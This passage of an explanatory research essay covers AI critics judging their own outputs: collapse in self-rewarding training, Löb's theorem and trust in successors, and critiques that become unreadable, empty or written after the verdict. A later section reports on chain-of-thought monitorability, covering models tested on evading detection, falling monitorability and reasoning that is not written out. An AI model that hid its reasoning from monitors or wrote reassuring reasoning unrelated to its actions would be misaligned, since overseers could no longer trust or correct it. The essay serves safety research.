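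The guarantee is therefore compatible with the collapse results and describes much the same process. With β = 0.01, which fits n = 10,000, one ideal update raises the odds between two answers to the power of 101. The wrong answer, at 40%, starts with odds of 1.14 to 1 over the right answer, at 35%. After one update, its odds are about 700,000 to 1.

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* also claims that repeated rounds overcome a poor start. Its bound on the share of exceptions is proportional to

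1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2)

where T is the number of rounds and κ₀ is the average, over prompts, of 1 divided by the initial probability of the favourite response. The second term measures the effect of the starting model, and it shrinks quickly as T grows.

But c is the lowest confidence in any round, including the start, so a poor start keeps c low and still affects the bound after many rounds. Because the favourite's initial probability is at least c, κ₀ can't exceed 1/c. The term that fades is therefore no larger than the term that stays, and further rounds can improve the bound by at most a factor of two.

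This can matter a lot for long responses. If a model gives each word of its favourite 100-word response a probability of 90%, the whole response has a probability of about 0.003%. Then 1/√c is at least 194, and n has to be very large before the bound is useful.

The theory helps explain why self-rewarding training often works at first. Becoming more confident improves accuracy when a model's most common answer is right more often than a random attempt, as in the example with 100 questions. The theory can't explain how a model would detect that its most common answer is wrong.

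### The liar paradox and Tarski's theorem

The logical argument is much older than machine learning. It begins with the liar paradox, the sentence "This sentence is false". If the sentence is true, it is false, and if it is false, it is true.

In 1933 the logician Alfred Tarski used the paradox to prove a theorem. He required any definition of truth to satisfy a condition for every sentence. For example, "Snow is white" must be true if and only if snow is white. He then considered formal languages that can express basic arithmetic. Every sentence in such a language can have a code number, so statements about numbers can also be statements about sentences.

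Suppose the language could define "true" for all its own sentences. We could then construct a sentence L that is equivalent to "the sentence with code number k is not true", where k is L's own code number. L would hold if and only if L is not true. But by Tarski's condition, L is true if and only if L holds, which is a contradiction. The language therefore can't define its own truth. A richer language can define truth for it, but defining truth for that richer language takes a still richer one.

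Tarski's hierarchy of languages looks like a chain of critiques, in which C2 judges a critique and C3 judges C2. But each of Tarski's languages can express something that the one below it can't, and a C3 judge with the same weights as the C2 judge has no such advantage.

### Löb's theorem and trust in a successor

In 1955, Martin Löb published a theorem related to Tarski's, but about proof rather than truth. He showed that a system strong enough for arithmetic can prove "if P is provable in this system, then P is true" only for statements P that it can already prove, even though the principle seems reasonable to accept.

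Write □P for "the system can prove P", and suppose that the system can prove "if □P, then P". The argument runs as follows:

1. As with the liar, construct a sentence S that is equivalent to "if □S, then P".
2. If the system could prove S, it could also prove that it had done so, which is □S. From S and □S it could derive P. So □S implies □P, and the system can follow this reasoning itself.
3. By assumption, the system can prove "if □P, then P". Together with step 2, this proves "if □S, then P".
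4. But that is equivalent to S, so the system has proved S and can therefore prove □S.
5. Steps 3 and 4 together prove P.

One example of P is Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A system that could prove "if Goldbach's conjecture is provable in this system, then it is true" could also prove the conjecture itself. If P is a contradiction such as 0 = 1, Löb's theorem implies that a consistent system can't prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

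In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied Löb's theorem to an agent that can build a successor. Their agent acts only if it can prove that the action serves its goal, and it considers building a successor that follows the same rule with the same axioms. The agent can't foresee everything the successor will do. It knows only that the successor will have proved each action acceptable, so it needs to prove that whatever the successor proves is true. By Löb's theorem, the agent can't prove this about a system as strong as its own.

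The agent can trust a successor that uses a weaker system. But that successor can trust only one with an even weaker system, so each generation loses some reasoning power. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways around this obstacle but considered the underlying problem only partly solved.

### Trust by degrees

Both theorems concern certainty, and the obstacles are smaller for a system that uses probabilities. Earlier in 2013, Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász had shown that a system can assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities and be almost exactly right about them. If the probability it assigns to a statement lies strictly between two bounds, the system is certain that it does.

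One version of the liar paradox is the sentence "The system gives this sentence a probability below 50%." If the probability were below 50%, the system would give 100% to that fact, and therefore to the sentence itself. If it were above 50%, the system would give the sentence 0%. Both cases are contradictory, so the probability must be exactly 50%. The system can give 100% to the claim that this probability lies between 49.9% and 50.1%, but only 50% to the claim that the probability is below 50%. This small uncertainty about its own probabilities avoids the paradox. The proof shows that suitable probabilities exist, but doesn't provide a practical way to compute them.

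In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues described the logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them over time. It works like a market in which traders buy and sell shares in statements, and the price of a share is the statement's probability. The algorithm sets prices so that no efficient trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

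A logical inductor learns to treat its future probabilities as reliable. Roughly, its current probability for a statement, conditional on its later giving that statement a probability above 90%, is at least about 90%. This holds only in the long run, and the algorithm is far too slow for practical use.

The self-trust also depends on more than self-reference. A separate process gives the market a growing list of proved statements, and traders who bet against them lose. In the terms used for learned critics, the proofs are an external anchor.

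### Do these theorems apply to learned critics?

The theorems of Tarski, Gödel and Löb don't show that a model can't judge itself. Some discussions of self-critique cite them as if they did, but most steps in that inference fail.

| Premise of the theorems | Does a learned critic meet it? |
|---|---|
| Conclusions follow from axioms by fixed rules | No. Verdicts come from learned weights and can change with the wording of a prompt |
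| The system accepts everything that follows from what it accepts | No. A critic can accept two statements and reject their consequence |
| The system is consistent | No. A critic may accept two answers that contradict each other |
| Trust must cover every statement without exception | No. A developer may be satisfied with a low error rate |
| The system can refer to itself | In part. People can write sentences about the critic's verdicts |

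The last premise does give critics a liar sentence: "The critic will reject this sentence." The sentence is false if the critic accepts it and true if the critic rejects it, so either verdict is wrong and no critic can be right about everything. But this is one error on a sentence that nobody needs the critic to judge, and it doesn't make the critic wrong about arithmetic or cause its standards to drift.

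A critic still can't show that it is reliable from its verdicts alone, for a much simpler reason that doesn't involve formal logic. As with the chains of critiques, a judge can accept the same share of answers, and its copies can confirm the same share of verdicts, while accuracy falls.

A critic's verdicts can sometimes show that it is unreliable. If it accepts two incompatible answers to the same question on 12 occasions, it has made at least 12 mistakes. But a critic that never contradicts itself may still be wrong. Statisticians can also estimate the error rates of three or more judges from how often they agree, provided that the judges make independent errors and do better than chance. The verdicts can't show whether these conditions hold, and copies of one model are unlikely to make independent errors.

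The best argument for the analogy is that self-rewarding training resembles Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's agent. In both, a system has to approve a successor whose judgement is about as good as its own, and its approval can't count as independent evidence. The theorems could also apply directly to a future system that changed its own code only after proving that the change was safe, because Löb's theorem would limit what it could prove about successors that used the same axioms.

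A stronger objection to using the theorems to explain today's failures is that they apply equally to every system that meets their premises, so they can't explain why Rentschler and Roberts' model rose above 90% accuracy on its own verdicts while Zhou's stayed at 20%. They also predict the wrong kind of failure. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's agent is too cautious, because it can't approve a successor that may be good, whereas self-judging models usually fail by approving too much.

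The remedies differ as well. The system needs stronger axioms to overcome Löb's obstacle, and collecting more examples doesn't help. A developer can measure a critic's reliability, however, and nothing in Tarski's or Löb's theorems prevents this. If experts check 100 randomly chosen verdicts and find five mistakes, the estimated error rate is 5%, with a standard error of about two percentage points.

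## When do critiques become unreadable or empty?

Experts can estimate a critic's error rate by checking its verdicts, without reading its critiques. But someone who has to correct an answer, or decide whether to trust a verdict that no expert has checked, also needs the critic's reasons.

### Four kinds of opacity

The word "opaque" covers four separate problems. The table gives an invented critique for each, all about the incorrect sum 505579 + 900050 = 1505629, where the digit at index 6 should be 4.

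| Problem | Invented critique | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Unreadable text | "c6 5·9 vier nocarry 五 bad bad 4 go" | Give people a time limit and count how often they can say which digit to change |
| Fluent but empty text | "The addition contains an error that undermines the result." | Count the reasons that point to a place in the answer |
| Reasons that did not produce the verdict | "The digit at index 6 should be 4, because 5 + 9 ends in 4", from a critic that rejects any answer labelled as a small model's work | Change the label, keep the sum the same and see whether the verdict changes |
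| A bare score | "2 out of 10" | Check whether there are any reasons at all, and test the score against known answers |

The critique about 5 + 9 is true and would help someone fix the sum. It misleads only a reader who takes it as a record of how the critic decided, and so expects the critic to catch the same mistake in an answer without the label. An unreadable critique might be an accurate record that nobody can follow. A developer who measures one of these problems learns little about the other three.

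### How text could become unreadable

If training rewards a critic only for a correct verdict, the wording of its critique affects the reward only through that verdict, so nothing in the reward keeps the critique readable. Odd wording that happens to accompany correct verdicts becomes more probable, and these changes can accumulate. The altered text may still help the model reach its verdict. In self-critique, the next reader is a copy of the model with the same weights, which may be able to use text that people can't.

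Some developers leave the reasoning out of the reward. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) reports that DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1-Zero with rule-based rewards for the answer and the output format, without directly considering the content of the reasoning.

R1-Zero reasoned well, but *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the model's text was hard to read and mixed languages. DeepSeek links this to the base model's training in several languages, especially English and Chinese. For the next model, R1, the developers began with thousands of examples of conversational reasoning and added a reward for keeping to one language. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the language reward slightly lowered performance but made the text more readable.

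The small loss could mean that mixing languages had helped the model a little, or only that adding an objective lowers performance. Mixing languages is also a mild form of unreadability, since a bilingual reader might follow the text. A reward for consistent language doesn't penalize a critique written in perfect English that has no content.

### Right answers that people could not check

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tested readability on people in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). They trained a model from the GPT-4 family on school mathematics and rewarded it only for correct final answers. Accuracy rose, but the solutions grew longer as the model solved each question in several ways. Late in training the solutions became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still correct. Every run included a small penalty for moving away from the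 original model, but this did not keep the text readable.

Human contractors had 45 seconds to judge each solution. They could reliably tell the model's right solutions from its wrong ones before the training, but they were slower and less accurate afterward, particularly on questions the model couldn't reliably solve, where a check matters most.

Some of this loss may come from length, because a long solution is hard to check in 45 seconds even if every sentence is clear. A critic trained only on its verdicts has the same gap in its reward, but the texts in this experiment were solutions, and nobody trained a critic to write critiques.

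### Training against a small verifier

To restore readability, Kirchner and colleagues set up a game between a "prover", which writes solutions, and a smaller verifier, which scores them. The prover should write solutions that the verifier accepts, correct ones in its helpful role and wrong ones in its "sneaky" role. Solutions count as legible to the verifier if it accepts the helpful prover's correct work and rejects the sneaky prover's wrong work.

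Each round starts by training a new verifier on equal numbers of right and wrong solutions from earlier provers. The prover is then trained against that verifier by reinforcement learning. In every round, known answers determine which solutions are correct, so the standard of correctness comes from outside the game.

The most effective reward in their experiments subtracts the average verifier score for the question from each solution's score. For example, a helpful solution that scores 0.6 above average earns 0.6 if it is correct and −0.6 if it is wrong. A solution that scores below average earns −1 either way, so a correct but unconvincing solution earns less than the convincing wrong one. In the sneaky role, the signs for right and wrong are reversed.

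This reward gives heavy weight to writing solutions the small verifier can follow. When Kirchner and colleagues prioritized correctness instead, the verifier did not become steadily harder to fool. They suspect that the helpful and sneaky solutions had developed different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without checking the mathematics.

After several rounds, contractors could judge the helpful prover's solutions about as well as those of the original model. The helpful prover was much more accurate than the original but less accurate than the model trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a "legibility tax". They suggest avoiding it by letting the model reason in any form and then write a separate explanation for the reader.

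The contractors also found the sneaky prover's later solutions harder to judge, although this result comes from a pilot study with design flaws. Text that is easy for a small verifier to read can therefore be convincing and wrong. The game protects readers only if the verifier learns to reject such text, which requires problems with known answers. The verifier returned only a score, so the experiment made the policy's text readable but did not explain the critic's verdicts.

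### Can a copy read what people can't?

The effect of verifier size is indirect evidence about when critiques become unreadable. The prover-verifier game worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's training compute. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard for people to read, and the verifier did not become more robust from round to round.

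This fits the idea that a prover is under less pressure to be clear when its reader is equally capable. Kirchner and colleagues also suggest that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself, and they don't rule out badly chosen training settings as the cause. The verifier matched the prover in size but did not share its weights during the game. The results don't show that the verifier understood the solutions that people could not.

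Even a critique in plain English can be poorly matched to its reader. In one case from *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model revised a martial-arts story after reading one of two critiques. The critique from a 32-billion-parameter model scored 9.00 for quality, but the reviser's adherence to it scored only 3.50. The critique from an 8-billion-parameter model scored 8.33 for quality and 8.75 for adherence.

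The larger critic recommended redesigning the symbolism, motives, climax, ending and dialogue, but the reviser adopted only isolated parts. The smaller critic recommended local changes. The researchers selected cases with this mismatch, so the cases don't show how common it is. This one does suggest a reason, other than a private language, why a reader the same size as the critic might make more use of a critique.

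### Does unreadable reasoning help the model?

Jose's *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025) seemed to show that R1 often reasoned in text that people couldn't follow. R1 answered 100 graduate-level science questions three times each, without seeing the multiple-choice options, and GPT-4o scored the reasoning for illegibility. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist reran the same code with a different company's copy of R1.

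| Result | Original host | New host |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility (higher is worse) | 4.31 | 2.28 |
| Attempts scoring 7 or more for illegibility | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

The remaining answers were partly correct. Most of the unreadable text apparently came from how the original host ran the model, not from R1's training, so a developer who finds gibberish in a critic's output should test another copy of the model before blaming the reward.

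Of the 60 attempts that scored at least 7 for illegibility, 42 were also wrong. On questions where the original attempts averaged at least 7, the original host's copy of R1 was wrong 78% of the time and the new host's copy 48%. Choosing the questions where the original attempts were least readable probably exaggerates this difference, but nothing here suggests that the gibberish helped R1.

Jose found the new results convincing and accepted that the paper lacked good evidence for some of its conclusions. But Jose pointed out that unreadable reasoning could be worse than readable reasoning and still better than none. Jose had found little overall correlation between legibility and correctness across 100 attempts at each of 100 questions. Testing the point directly would require stopping the model when its text becomes unreadable and comparing its answer at that point with the one it reaches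 by continuing. Nostalgebraist agreed that the new run did not do this.

Other evidence suggests that R1's reasoning is normally readable. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025), an automated rater gave R1, two Gemini models and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B legibility scores above 99% on difficult tasks, and no piece of reasoning scored below 50%. But R1 was trained with a reward for keeping to one language, so its score doesn't show what happens without that reward. The rater was also a language model, and might be able to read text that people can't.

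### Fluent critiques with nothing in them

The evidence that critiques become empty is better than the evidence that they become unreadable, because it comes from training a critic. Wang and colleagues found in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* that rewarding a judge only for its verdicts made its reasons worse. They also sorted the reasons by how closely each engaged with the responses being judged.

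Before training, most of the judge's reasons cited evidence, such as the exact location of an error. After training on verdicts alone, the judge relied more on statements such as "the code has a logical error", which don't locate the fault, and on general remarks, such as saying that one response is more detailed. DeepSeek-R1, which labelled the flaws in the reasons, also found more uncheckable claims. When the reward covered both verdicts and reasons, 98.7% of the reasons cited evidence.

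Wang and colleagues attribute the change to the effort that checking takes. If emojis or length predict the preferred response almost as well as careful reading, a critic can stop reading carefully and keep nearly all its reward. This explanation is more specific than the one for unreadable text, since it identifies a shortcut that training can reinforce. The policy also did worse when trained against the verdict-only judge, scoring 62.0% on a creative-writing test, compared with 69.1% when trained against the judge with both rewards.

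Rewarding a critic for useful feedback doesn't fully prevent empty critiques. A generic comment such as "Check your working" could still prompt a model to look again and catch a mistake. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) therefore keeps a critique for training only if the revised answer is correct and the critique passes a separate check for relevance and usefulness. Comparing these revisions with ones made after only "check again" would show how much the critique's content contributed.

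A reward for substance may add little when other parts of the reward already discourage empty critiques. *PaperCritic* (2026) trains a model to review scientific papers and rewards three things: soundness, substance and coverage of what a review should address. Removing the substance reward did less damage than removing either of the others, though the model's recall still fell.

### Can someone else reach the verdict from the reasons?

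*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for empty reasoning that a developer could adapt to critics. The researchers remove the answer from a model's reasoning and give the rest to a second model, which answers once with the question and once without it. If the two answers match, the reasoning counts as sufficient.

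In the running example, the second model could use the critique "5 + 9 ends in 4, but the answer has 5" to reject the sum without seeing it, but it couldn't do so with "The columns need careful attention". With only two possible verdicts, however, two random guesses agree half the time, so a critic's result would need to be compared with chance. Yu and colleagues mostly chose tasks with more than two possible answers.

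When a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model was trained on 40 reasoning tasks with rewards for correct answers, sufficiency fell on 17 of them. On one matrix task, accuracy improved while the reasoning shrank to a general plan without the intermediate results. Sufficiency did not fall on the other 23, so the results don't show a general trend towards empty reasoning. Tasks that started with clear reasoning tended to end with it, with a correlation of 0.62 between the starting and final values.

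A small amount of training on good worked examples before reinforcement learning improved sufficiency. Rewarding sufficiency directly also improved it, and accuracy stayed about the same.

### Reasons written after the decision

A sufficient critique may still have had no influence on the verdict. Yu and colleagues test for influence by interrupting the reasoning and asking for an immediate answer. If the reasoning has T tokens and p_k is the probability of the final answer after the first k, its causal importance is

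(1/T) × the sum over k of JS(p_k, p_T)

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two probabilities are equal and grows as they separate. A critic that gives "wrong" a probability of 95% before it writes anything, and at every later point, scores zero. It had already decided, and the critique came afterwards.

Causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks, and it ended below 0.1 on 18. Where both measures ended low, a model trained to answer without reasoning did about as well or better, so the reasoning had contributed little. The 0.1 threshold might not suit a critic that chooses between two verdicts. If the probability of "wrong" jumps from 50% to 95% halfway through a critique, the reasons clearly mattered, but causal importance is only about 0.07 with natural logarithms.

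In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had five judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters compare two summaries that the same model had written with the same content. One was labeled as the work of a language model and the other as the work of a traditional program. Tapwal and colleagues swapped the labels, asked for a verdict, then revealed the true labels. Judges that gave a direct verdict changed it 76% to 85% of the time.

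The rate was only 5% to 22% when the judges first had to write notes with quotations and then score the summaries from those notes alone, without editing them. This may overstate the improvement, because these judges also declared far more ties. Without labels, they called 82% to 94% of equal pairs a tie, while the direct judges almost never did. A tie is the right verdict for equal summaries, but a judge that always declares a tie will never change its verdict, even if its reasons are poor.

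Other results are hard to interpret. True labels moved the direct judges towards the favoured summary, but swapped labels hardly moved them. The measured change in the explanations is also implausibly large. By the published formula, a distance of 0.75 to 0.81 means that the numerical representations of two explanations of the same verdict point in largely opposite directions. Tapwal and colleagues give no confidence intervals. The label swap is still a good design, because a changed verdict shows that something other than the text affected it.

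Grading the quality of an explanation can't replace such a test. Sun and colleagues' method, DeCert, checks whether the stated reasons would justify the verdict. A critic that decides by the label and then finds a real fault would pass this check.

### Reasoning text in the newest models

Developers of large models face a related problem when they read a model's reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about a model's behaviour. It found that longer reasoning tended to be easier to monitor, and that reinforcement learning at the scale then in use did not appear to reduce monitorability meaningfully. Readers of the study pointed out that this was an average result, and that monitorability fell on some tasks that needed little reasoning, where the reasoning text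 had become shorter during training.

By September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra had reported lower monitorability than for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The model card calls the decrease "substantial", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. OpenAI found no evidence of reasoning hidden inside ordinary text, so the decrease is not evidence that the text has become unreadable. A monitor can learn less about what Astra is doing even when the model's reasoning is in clear English.

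The findings come largely from tests where OpenAI told the model to avoid detection, and OpenAI rates Astra as better aligned than Sol overall. OpenAI still calls the trend serious and wants ways to audit models that don't depend on reasoning text. It has released datasets and code from its monitorability tests, so outside researchers can repeat part of the work on other models, but some of the tests use private data.

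The cause of the decrease is unclear. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes concern about "looped" transformers, which run the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation without writing it out. Several safety experts told Fortune that they worried less about Astra itself than that other companies might follow its example and take the technique further, until no reasoning is left to read. A critic built that way would give only a score, or a critique with no visible reasoning.

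Rewarding a model for clear reasoning is risky, because a model that earns reward for reassuring reasoning may learn to write reassuring text whatever it is doing. OpenAI therefore tries to keep a model's reasoning text hidden from the automated graders that set its reward. It disclosed that it had accidentally exposed the reasoning to graders during some of the training of recent models. Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, reviewed the evidence and mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis of the consequences.

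This creates a conflict in training critics, because grading the reasons is also how Wang and colleagues reduced empty ones. One compromise, similar to what Kirchner and colleagues suggest for solutions, is to grade the finished critique but not the reasoning before it. The critique then has to be readable and specific, and the reasoning remains available as separate evidence of how the critic decided.

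### The missing experiment

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that trains a critic on its own judgements for several rounds and measures whether people can still read its critiques. The claim that recursion makes critiques unreadable is therefore a conjecture based on related evidence. Kirchner and colleagues measured readability but trained a policy, Wang and colleagues trained a critic but used human labels, and Meta-Rewarding trained a judge on its own judgements but did not report whether people could still read them.

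A direct test could start four identical critics on answers with known faults, such as sums with one wrong digit and programs with one planted bug. All four would write a critique and a verdict, but their rewards would differ:

- The first would earn a reward when its verdict matches the known answer.
- The second would earn a reward when a copy with the same weights reads the critique and approves it.
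- The third would be like the second, but with a small model from another family as the reader.
- The fourth would earn a reward for a correct verdict and a correctly located fault.

After each round, every critic would judge the same fixed set of answers. People, a copy of the critic with the same weights, and a model from another family would then each have a limited time to find the fault from the critique. With 400 critiques per critic in each round, a fall in human success from 90% to 80% would be about four standard errors, so chance would be an unlikely explanation.

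If the conjecture is right, people will do steadily worse with the second critic's text while the copy does as well as before, and this gap will be smaller for the first and third critics. If people and the copy both do worse, the critiques have probably become empty. A further check would be to rewrite each critique in plain English without adding information. If the copy does equally well with the rewritten version, it didn't need the strange wording.
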